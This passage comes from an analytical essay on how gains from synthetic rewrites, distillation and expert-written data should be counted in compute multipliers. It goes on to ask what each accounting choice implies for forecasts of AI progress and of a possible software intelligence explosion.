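Roberts and colleagues trained networks on natural text from FineWeb-Edu and rewrites of it by SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. They used eleven values of R and measured loss on Paloma, a collection of 16 text sources that includes encyclopedia articles, web pages, social media and code. The estimated best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% at 10²². The compute needed to generate the rewrites explains much of this rise. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best network is a third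 of the rewriter's size, and generating a third of its training text would add about two-thirds to the compute. At 10²², the best network has about 22 billion parameters, and generation adds less than 2%.

They tested the forecast by training four networks of that size. The loss, in bits per byte, was 1.061 with natural text alone, 0.983 with 32% rewrites, 0.988 with 50%, and 1.052 with rewrites alone. The forecast for the 32% run was within 1.1% of the measured loss, although it was extrapolated from runs that used at most 1/33 of the compute.

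Most of the benefit comes from the first few rewrites. With the fitted constants, a mixture with 10% rewrites gets about 92% of the largest possible reduction in E. The value of another rewritten token therefore depends heavily on how many rewritten tokens the corpus already contains.

### Three accounts of one training run

The run with 32% rewrites trained a model with 21.9 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens, which took 6 × 21.9 billion × 76 billion, or 1.0 × 10²², operations. Generating the rewrites took 4 × 1.71 billion × 0.321 × 76 billion, or 1.7 × 10²⁰. Training SmolLM2 had taken 1.1 × 10²³, eleven times as much as the run. Roberts and colleagues count the compute for the run and for generating the rewrites, but not for training SmolLM2.

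To get a compute multiplier, we also need to know how much compute it would take to reach the same loss with natural text alone. The fitted curve gives an estimate of about 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

| Costs charged to the run | Operations | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 1.00 × 10²² | 32 |
| Training and generation | 1.02 × 10²² | 32 |
| Both, plus a hundredth of the rewriter's training | 1.13 × 10²² | 28 |
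| Both, plus a tenth of the rewriter's training | 2.1 × 10²² | 15 |
| Both, plus all of the rewriter's training | 1.23 × 10²³ | 2.6 |

The middle rows apply if the rewriter's training compute is divided among 100 or 10 similar runs. The right row depends on the decision. A developer choosing how to train the next model can ignore the compute used to train SmolLM2, because SmolLM2 is free to download. A developer who needs a better rewriter than any that exists has to count the compute needed to train one, and a forecaster estimating the total compute behind the result should also include the rewriter's training.

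Like compute, training text is a hidden input. SmolLM2 trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 145 times as many as the new network did. If text is the scarce resource, the new network depends on far more of it than its own token count suggests.

Counting operations also understates how much chip time generation takes, because generating text uses chips inefficiently. The rewrites come from FinePhrase, a public collection that took about 14,700 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to produce, according to *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). Each chip produced about 9,200 tokens a second, which used roughly 6% of its peak arithmetic speed. Training runs often reach around 40%. Generation would therefore add about a tenth to the run's chip time, compared with 1.7% when counting operations. However, many developers can use the same collection, and this run needed only about a twentieth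 of it.

The figure of 32 is uncertain because it relies on extrapolating to a natural-text run 32 times larger than any in the study. In the main fit, natural text alone would need 5 times as many tokens to match the mixture. A second fit to more of the runs gives 12 times as many, with a range of 6 to 45. If tokens grow with compute at the same rate in both fits, the second fit implies a compute multiplier of over 200.

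The multiplier also grows with scale, as it does whenever better data lowers E. Roberts and colleagues found that rewrites lowered the loss by about the same amount at every compute budget across a 3,333-fold range. Counting only training compute, the multiplier is about 4 at 10¹⁹ operations and 32 at 10²². Above 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, no amount of training on natural text would match the loss reached with rewrites. The second fit puts that limit at 1.75 × 10²⁴, about 200 times lower.

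### Different tests and a better corpus

Adding rewrites lowered the average loss on Paloma, but the effect varied widely across its 16 sources. Computer code alone accounts for a third of the improvement, and the loss got slightly worse on two samples of the web corpus C4. FineWeb-Edu contains very little code, whereas SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of it. Much of the gain therefore comes from covering material that FineWeb-Edu mostly lacks.

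Test scores give a different result again, showing almost no gain from the rewrites. On a set of science, common-sense and general-knowledge questions, the network trained on 32% rewrites got 62.2% right and the one trained on natural text alone got 61.9%. The rewrites did make the correct answers more probable, lowering the loss on those answers from 0.731 to 0.700.

Rewriting helps less when the natural corpus is better. When Roberts and colleagues replaced FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, the corpus from DataComp-LM, the best share of rewrites fell to about 8%, and rewriting reduced loss by 0.006 instead of 0.083. If that reduction stays the same at larger scales, their fitted curve for DCLM gives a multiplier of only about 1.2 at 10²² operations. Counting all of the rewriter's training compute against one run would lower this to 0.1, and roughly fifty runs would have to share that compute to break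 even. They measured the DCLM gain only in small runs, and the rewrites were still of FineWeb-Edu documents.

An earlier, often-quoted result came from a much weaker corpus. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) mixed unfiltered web text with rewrites by Mistral 7B. In the larger runs, a mixture with one-third rewrites reached the same loss as natural text 5 to 10 times faster. Rewrites alone were no faster than natural text. The best share of clear, encyclopedia-style rewrites was about 30% at every scale they tried, close to Roberts and colleagues' 32%. However, the result on DCLM suggests this isn't a general rule.

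Kang and colleagues didn't count the compute used for rewriting. By the formula above, rewriting takes about 1.6 times as much compute as training for a network of a billion parameters trained on one-third rewrites. Counting all of it against one run would reduce the speed-up from 5–10 times to 2–4 times. For a network of 100 billion parameters, the same rewriter would add only 1.6% to the training compute.

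This advantage of scale depends on whether large networks need large rewriters, and so far they don't seem to. Kang and colleagues got better results from rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter model than by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better and sometimes worse. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports that rewriters of 12 to 27 billion parameters took 5 to 10 times as much chip time as small ones and usually gave worse results, and that the wording of the instructions mattered more than the rewriter's size.

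Text written from scratch was less useful for training than rewrites. Kang and colleagues had Mistral 7B write textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. Networks trained only on these chapters had a notably higher loss than those trained on web text, especially with small amounts of data. A mix with one-third textbook text did help, but only after about 20 billion tokens. Some theorists had predicted that any training on model-written text would degrade a network, an effect called model collapse. Kang and colleagues saw signs of it with textbooks but none with rewrites. They tested only one generation, though, and model collapse should be worst when each model trains on the output of the one before.

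### Do paraphrases lose value as networks grow?

Qin and colleagues were much more pessimistic about paraphrasing. They applied their effective-data formula to paraphrases by the same SmolLM2 model, with up to 16 versions of each document. In their fit, a paraphrased token loses value quickly as networks grow and as fresh text becomes more plentiful. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, unlimited paraphrasing is worth as much as fresh text about seven times the size of the corpus for a network of 100 million parameters, 0.7 times for 600 million and 0.03 times for 7 billion. They conclude that paraphrasing stops helping at about 7 billion parameters, although the largest network they trained had 600 million. They also leave out the compute used to generate the paraphrases, arguing that a developer can produce them separately from training. Counting it would reduce the benefit for small networks,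 where they found paraphrasing helped most.

Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter run as evidence against this forecast. Replacing a third of the fresh text with rewrites lowered the loss in that run, so a rewritten token was worth more on average than a fresh one. Qin and colleagues' formula rules this out because it never values a paraphrased token above a fresh one.

The choice of test text may explain much of the conflict. Qin and colleagues measured loss on held-out documents from the corpus they trained on. According to Roberts and colleagues' derivation, rewrites can't lower E in that case, and the best share of rewrites in their fits was zero for C4 and Wikipedia. So paraphrases might do little to help a large network predict more text of the same kind, but still help it with code or mathematics that the corpus covers poorly. Qin and colleagues also added paraphrases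 to a fixed corpus, whereas the 22-billion-parameter run used them in place of fresh text that was still available.

### When no better rewriter exists

A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Roberts and colleagues simulated this with a corpus of 5 billion tokens and networks of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For each network size, they trained a rewriter of the same size for one pass over the corpus. To teach it to follow instructions, they used 7 million tokens of rewrites from a large model, GLM-5.2. This was too little text to pass on much knowledge. The rewriter then produced many new versions of the corpus.

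At all four sizes, the best mixture of natural text and rewrites beat the best run on natural text alone. The best share of rewrites again rose with compute, going from 13% at the smallest budget to 71% at the largest for the 3-billion-parameter network. The largest budget was enough for 24 passes over the natural text. With 71% rewrites, the network trained for about five passes over the natural text and one pass over about 58 billion rewritten tokens, and reached a loss of about 1.165. Training for 24 passes on natural text alone ended at a loss of 1.512, and the lowest loss during that run was 1.241.

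The order of these results doesn't depend on which parts of the compute are counted. The budgets already include generation. Training the rewriter took as much compute as one pass over the corpus, so including it would raise the largest budget by 4% and the smallest by a third. No run on natural text alone reached the loss of the best mixture, and more passes over that text made the loss worse, so the compute multiplier under this recipe is infinite. The size of the gain in units of data is unknown, because Roberts and colleagues used only one corpus size.

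Better regularization would probably narrow the gap. The runs on natural text overfitted after about three epochs, and Roberts and colleagues had scaled their settings up from a small network instead of tuning them for repetition. The benefit of the rewrites also varied by task. They helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but on general questions the 3-billion-parameter network did better with natural text alone until the budget passed six epochs. For the smallest network, natural text alone was best on those questions at all but one budget. Some of the rewrites contained arithmetic mistakes and invented details, but nobody measured how common these were or how much harm they did.

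### Distillation and the frontier

Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI describes a problem with counting distillation as a gain in effective compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a known capability, but it doesn't make new capabilities possible. Suppose the largest training run so far took 10²⁵ operations, and distillation lets a smaller model match the result with 10²⁴. The compute multiplier is 10, so by the usual definition, a run of 10²⁵ operations using distillation should perform like an ordinary run of 10²⁶. But that would require a teacher of that quality, and none exists.

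Ho's example of the savings is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. This looks like a multiplier of more than 30 if only DistilBERT's own training is counted. There is no gain if the teacher's training is included, because the total is then 103% of the original compute.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested the accounting systematically on students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The total cost is roughly:

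C = 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

The terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher on the student's text and to train the teacher. S marks the student's parameters and tokens, and T marks the teacher's. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train the teacher, the best student always had a higher loss than a network of the same size trained directly with the same total compute. When the teacher already existed or had other uses, distillation could reach a lower loss than direct training, but only up to a certain compute budget, beyond which direct training caught up. That budget was higher for larger students. A better teacher didn't always help, because a weak student can fail to imitate a much stronger teacher.

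These experiments assumed plentiful text, so the directly trained network could always use its extra compute to train on more of it. A developer with a fixed corpus can't do that. Distillation can then be worthwhile even when the teachers' training compute is counted, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where the student's loss fell below the estimated floor for single networks.

Ho's argument seems to rule out students exceeding their teachers. The 22-billion-parameter run is compatible with that argument, since it mostly reduced the compute needed for existing abilities. The run had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of Paloma's 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute, but the network trained on natural text alone already beat the rewriter on six of them. The rewriter was also a version of SmolLM2 tuned to follow instructions, which had made it worse at predicting ordinary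 text. The run beat the original SmolLM2 on only three sources, and it did worse than both versions on average. According to the fitted law, matching the rewriter on code would take about 4 × 10²³ operations, almost four times what the rewriter's own training took.

The experiments on 5 billion tokens challenge Ho's point more strongly. The rewriter was no larger than the new network and had seen no more natural text, yet its output let the new network beat every run without rewrites. By getting more out of a fixed corpus, the generated text raised the frontier for that corpus and network size. Ho's point holds best when the new network learns from the output of a model trained with more compute or more data. No public experiment has tested whether a frontier developer can get the same benefit from its own best model on trillions of tokens.

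### When someone else pays for the compute

Distillation can also make a company's training look more efficient than it is, because some of the gain comes from compute that another company used to train the original model. In September 2026, as The Next Web reported, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

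The European Union's guidelines for general-purpose models count training compute more broadly and include the generation of synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. For distilled models, they also add the compute of the original model, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The total matters because the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The broader count makes sense for a regulator who wants to know what a model might be able to do. It would be less useful for measuring progress, because adding a teacher's full compute to each of its students counts the same compute many times.

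### Data made by people

The cost of expert-written data and training environments is harder to measure in compute because most of it is labour. A chemist might write a difficult problem and a worked solution, or engineers might build a copy of a shopping website where a model can practise placing orders. A count of arithmetic operations includes the compute the model uses when it trains on the problem or attempts the order, but not the months of work that went into making the problem or the website.

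One way to convert this labour into compute is to calculate how much compute the same money would buy. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed, $1 billion would buy about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, somewhat more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. On that basis, a developer who spends $1 billion on expert data could have bought one very large training run instead. But if the price of compute halves, the same work becomes equivalent to two such runs, even though the data and the wages haven't changed.

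The conversion measures only what the data cost, and the benefit of the data could be much larger or smaller. As with a rewriter, the cost per model also depends on how many models use the data. A set of chemistry problems can help train several generations of models, at least until the models can solve every problem. The developer then has to pay the chemists to write harder ones.

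## Three ways to count data gains, and what each implies for forecasts

Market prices are a poor way to convert expert data into compute, but a forecaster who wants one total for AI progress has to value the data somehow. One option is to give every gain from data a fixed compute multiplier. Another is to keep compute as the common unit but let the exchange rate change with the size of the network and the corpus. A third is to count data on a separate axis and avoid the conversion. A forecaster can compare these options by whether each gives a finite number, whether that number holds at another scale, and whether it can be combined with other gains.

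### One multiplier for everything

Epoch AI's estimates, Amodei's figures and Anthropic's earlier safety policy all count better data the same way as a better optimizer, by the compute it saves. These multipliers help a developer divide one budget among things as different as a cleaner corpus, a new optimizer and a larger cluster, because they show which would save the most compute. Anson Ho also gives a historical reason in a review for Epoch AI. Developers have long raised capabilities mainly by using more training compute, so researchers came to describe every other improvement in terms of compute.

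When text is plentiful and better data only makes each token more useful, the compute multiplier is finite and the same at every scale, and two such gains multiply. Otherwise, all three can fail. The multiplier can be infinite once text runs out, and a filter's multiplier can fall below 1 in longer training runs. Patel and Han's data and recipes together gave a gain of about 15-fold, although their separate gains multiply to 44-fold.

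A common unit can also make different things look alike. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of efficiency, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Although these figures are similar, two concern training and the other concerns the cost of running a model, which Byrnes thinks fell mostly because of distillation.

Defenders of the multiplier can reply that it only needs to hold under the conditions where it was measured. Patel and Han's factor of 12 applies to runs of 10¹⁹ operations, ten fairly easy tests in English and a developer with enough text. Under those conditions, the factor is enough for a developer to choose between the two corpora. Even if the curves for old and new data aren't parallel, the distance between them at one level of performance is still a saving in compute.

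But forecasters use multipliers far outside the conditions in which they were measured. In *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032* (2026), a debate with Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt discusses whether automated researchers could match Anthropic's Mythos with only GPT-3's training compute. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, puts GPT-3 at about 3 × 10²³ operations and Mythos at a little over a thousand times as much. Closing a thousandfold gap takes three years if efficiency improves tenfold a year, about six years if it improves threefold, and about 15 at the 1.57-fold rate from Patel and Han's small runs.

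Patel objects in the debate that a developer in 2022 who had GPT-3.5 but no human experts to supply data would have found it very hard to make the model better at coding. If so, part of the gap is a shortage of data rather than compute, and a rate of progress in compute units can't show how long that part would take to close.

### An exchange rate that varies

Qin and colleagues have the most developed alternative to a fixed multiplier. In their formula, the value of a repeated or paraphrased token, η, depends on network size, fresh tokens per parameter and the amount of derived text. The formula lets them sort training runs by what limits them. A run is compute-bound if more passes over the same text would still lower the loss. It is data-bound if new text would lower the loss but more passes would not. It is model-bound if only a larger network would help.

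The table applies their fitted constants for repetition to networks with 20 unique tokens per parameter. After r extra epochs, one more repeated token is worth e^(−r/R*) of a fresh one. Repeating a corpus can replace at most R* times its size in fresh text. The last column gives the inverse of e^(−r/R*) for r = 4.

| Parameters | Unique tokens | Loss that repetition can remove | Loss that only new text can remove | Repeated tokens worth one fresh token after five epochs |
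|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 0.93 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.34 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 15 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.02 | 0.07 | about 1,200 |

The exchange rate is finite in every row, but it rises more than 700-fold between the smallest network and one of Chinchilla's size. It also rises without limit with the number of epochs. Qin and colleagues therefore recommend that a developer with little text and little compute first add compute, then increase compute and fresh text in equal proportion, and eventually look mainly for fresh text.

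There is good evidence that the rate isn't constant. When Qin and colleagues fixed R*, as Muennighoff and colleagues had done, the formula was about 40% worse at predicting runs left out of the fit. It is less clear that they have found how the rate changes. They fitted the formula to networks of 14 million and 30 million parameters and predicted the losses of networks up to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8%. For the 7-billion-parameter network in the table, an error of that size would be 0.15, twice the entire gain available from repetition. The networks in the last two rows are also far larger than the largest one they studied. Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend with tokens per parameter.

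This framework lets a forecaster put gains from repeated and paraphrased tokens on one scale, at least for one corpus, because test scores in Qin and colleagues' runs followed held-out loss along a single curve for both. A new training recipe may require new constants, since stronger weight decay alone changes how much repetition helps. Refitting takes a lot of compute, as the experiments for two kinds of derived data took more than 250,000 hours on H100 chips. The formula also can't represent data that is better than the original corpus, such as expert demonstrations, because η can't exceed 1.

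### A separate axis for data

Beren Millidge would forecast compute, algorithms and data as three separate terms. One reason to separate them is that they depend on different inputs and can run into different limits. Millidge compares recent progress to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over generations. Models do better partly because developers train them on material that resembles the tests, which raises scores without raising aptitude. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have started to contribute more and suggests that they could take over as easy data improvements run out. A forecast with separate terms can represent that change, which a single trend would conceal.

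Measuring data gains in units of data often keeps the number finite and stable. For a developer limited to a trillion tokens, doubling the value of each token was equivalent to doubling compute at first, but three years later no finite amount of compute could match it. It was equivalent to doubling the data throughout. Other data multipliers change with scale, as in the transfer experiments of Hernandez and colleagues.

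A data multiplier, even one of a thousand, is no help when the old data contains nothing relevant. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this is true of most kinds of work. The web has plenty of advice about negotiating or running a company, but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. Training on such text is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Coding is the main exception, because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself.

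In the LessWrong discussion of Millidge's essay, one commenter suggested a possible unit for this kind of gap by asking what it would cost to give every major job the treatment that mathematics and coding now get. The commenter also asked how quickly that cost would fall as AI took over part of the work.

It is also hard to decide which gains count as data gains. Millidge includes the move from raw web pages to carefully selected ones. Greenblatt says the step from OpenWebText to FineWeb is "better described as an algorithmic improvement", because researchers can make it with some GPUs and no expert-written data. By Greenblatt's definition, most of Patel and Han's twelvefold data gain counts as algorithmic, and "data" means mainly what people write or label for training.

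Companies also use compute to generate data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026), an article on an AI news site, cites guesses that this takes around 20% of their compute. Forecasters who count that compute and the resulting text separately have to avoid counting the same gain twice.

So even if data has a separate axis, we still need a formula that combines it with compute and algorithms. The LessWrong commenter also objected that most algorithmic progress may be data progress, but it "still counts". That is true for today's capabilities, but the distinction matters for a forecast if gains from data will continue at a different rate from other gains.

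### What the share of data does to a forecast

Forecasts of a "software intelligence explosion" are especially sensitive to how data gains are counted. In this scenario, AI systems take over AI research and improve algorithms and data faster and faster without needing more chips. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe the usual test, which uses a quantity r called the returns to research. If doubling research inputs doubles software efficiency, r is 1; if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2. Progress speeds itself up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

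One of their estimates divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs:

r = g_A / (ε·g_K + (1 − ε)·g_L)

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of software efficiency, compute and research staff, and ε is the weight on compute. They set g_A = 1.1, g_K = 1.3, g_L = 0.85 and ε = 0.67, which gives r ≈ 0.96. The rates are continuously compounded, so g_A = 1.1 means a threefold gain per year. Replacing that with Ho's later guess of a tenfold gain gives r ≈ 2.0.

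If data accounts for two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale, as in Patel and Han's experiment, and those gains stop, the two estimates fall to about 0.33 and 0.69, both below the threshold. This is too pessimistic, because some of the staff and compute in the denominator worked on data and could move to something else. Still, data's share of the gain matters about as much here as the choice between a threefold and a tenfold rate. Ho and Whitfill make an equally large correction, dividing r by three if automated researchers can't get more compute for their experiments.

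Ho and Whitfill wrote that an explosion could be less likely if most software progress turned out to be data progress, though they added that AI systems might also improve data, by checking it or by building practice environments. In the later review for Epoch AI, Ho gives a reason that data progress could make an explosion more likely. Many algorithmic gains may depend on ever larger training runs, which wouldn't be available if compute stopped growing. Data-driven gains might escape this limit, in which case better practice environments alone could sustain an explosion. Ho doesn't know how far this could go. Ho also accepts that data gains may depend on scale, and the filtering experiments suggest that some do.

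One reader of Epoch AI's newsletter expected diminishing returns to set in before AI can do AI research. By then, the reader argued, companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on practice environments for every kind of office work, leaving fewer easy improvements for automated researchers to find.

Patel and Han similarly worry that selection can improve a fixed stock of web text only so far. They also report Greenblatt's argument that work on data might speed up a great deal, because an automated researcher could test one selection after another by training small models and comparing their scores. The two arguments are compatible, since automation could bring developers to the best available selection sooner, but they would then need another source of gains.

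Data from experts can't come from the crawl, and Greenblatt and Patel disagree about how much it matters. Greenblatt guesses that the leading companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, and thinks removing the last two doublings of expert data would make little difference. Patel replies that oil is only 1.5% of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. Both could be right, since Greenblatt is talking about the last increments and Patel about losing the whole supply. To help settle the question, Greenblatt suggests an experiment in which one team uses today's post-training methods with very little expert data and another uses 2024 methods with a lot of it. Greenblatt expects today's methods to do quite well.

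### Could models learn from far less data?

Data would matter less if models learned as efficiently as people. In the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a million-fold difference, though at 10 trillion tokens it would be 50,000-fold. He also doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. On this view, AI has improved mainly because developers have added more and better data and used compute to produce it. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to produce data, since the model tries a task many times and then learns from the attempts that a checker approves.

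A larger network needs less text to reach a given loss, but Patel argues from the Chinchilla formula that this can't close the gap. Suppose a run has the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. An infinitely large network could then reach the same loss with the text reduced by a factor of:

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The factor is 8.5 with the published constants and with those of Qin and colleagues, and 7.1 with those of Besiroglu and colleagues. Patel's "about 10" is therefore slightly high, but the factor varies little between fits and is the same for runs of every size. If a new method reaches the loss of a balanced run with a tenth of the text, the old method can't match that loss on the smaller corpus, however many parameters it uses. On that corpus, the new method has an infinite compute multiplier and a data multiplier of 10.

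Patel considers two common explanations for the human advantage. One is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, but the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, far too small to store a frontier model's parameters. The other is that people also learn from sight and sound, but blind or deaf people develop the same general intelligence with much less sensory input.

Readers of the essay questioned the use of loss, because people would be much worse than language models at predicting the next token, and a comparison based on loss therefore wouldn't show humans learning more efficiently. One reader added that models can learn a lot about a new language from material in their prompt. Another pointed out that a small fall in loss could bring a large improvement in ability, perhaps including the ability to learn new tasks from a few examples. These replies weaken the comparison with people,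 since the limit of 7.1 to 8.5 applies to loss and the gap between humans and models applies to skills, but they don't affect the limit itself. The fixed-corpus experiments show that better recipes can exceed the limit, with data multipliers of up to about 13 over weaker recipes on small corpora, but that is still far below a factor of thousands.

Other readers thought the focus on sample efficiency was a mistake, since existing methods are already transforming the economy. Patel partly agrees. A company can train a model once and use what it learned in billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can be worthwhile. But Patel expects this to work best for common tasks. Many jobs regularly involve unfamiliar problems, and for those, AI companies plan to have automated researchers find a more efficient way to learn. One reader called this plan circular because it relies on inefficient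 learners to discover efficient learning.

### When human data is no longer good enough

Forethought thinks the plan can work but that data will slow it down. Its September 2026 analysis describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best training data that a developer can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Filtering the web, paying bankers to build financial models and turning existing software into practice tasks all bring data closer to that ceiling. Going beyond it takes compute, because an AI system has to produce better work than any it has seen, for example by thinking about each demonstration for a long time. If many past efficiency gains came from improving data up to human level, forecasts that extrapolate from past gains predict progress that is too fast.

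Forethought expects this to slow progress once but not to prevent it from accelerating. In its example, without the data problem, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the data problem, these steps might take 6 months and 1.5 months. Both take 50% longer, but the second is still four times faster than the first.

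The conclusion depends on the delay factor staying the same. If it rose from 1.5 in the first step to 6 in the second, both steps would take six months and progress wouldn't accelerate. Forethought argues that the factor should stay the same because neither step can use a stock of better human data. That seems reasonable for the loss of human examples, but building harder tasks and checking the answers could take more work with each step.

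The effect might go the other way. Improving data may already be getting harder as it approaches the ceiling, in which case past trends already reflect that slowdown. After the ceiling, the difficulty would stop increasing, and progress could accelerate more than forecasters expect. Forethought considers a sudden change at the ceiling more likely. But it also notes that data in many areas is already close to human level, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. Experts can already write problems that they couldn't solve themselves but whose answers they can check.

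Forethought calls the second problem a "paradigm tax". Current models learned today's methods from millions of human-written explanations and examples. When AI systems invent new methods, no such material will exist, so they will have to write it or learn to manage with less. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion, but it gives no calculation for that limit. It is less confident about the period before the explosion, when a shortage of data on research work could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

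Forethought's argument that the quantity of data won't be a bottleneck is weaker. Forethought reasons that software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, so an explosion doesn't need a growing corpus. But most of the evidence for fast software progress measures savings in compute, and a compute multiplier alone can't show that models need less data. Forethought itself says it is unclear how much more sample-efficient training has become. The problem is less pressing because fixed compute limits how much text a developer can use.

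Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, and Tom Reed disagree about how easily AI will learn work outside the data centre. Transformer reports that Davidson expects efficient methods for learning digital tasks to work for physical ones too, with only a little real-world data. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, an AI could learn from more than 300 years of experience. Reed doubts that the first recordings would be enough, even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained each step. He thinks developers would have to learn how to use the recordings and then collect more, and he expects such delays to add several years.
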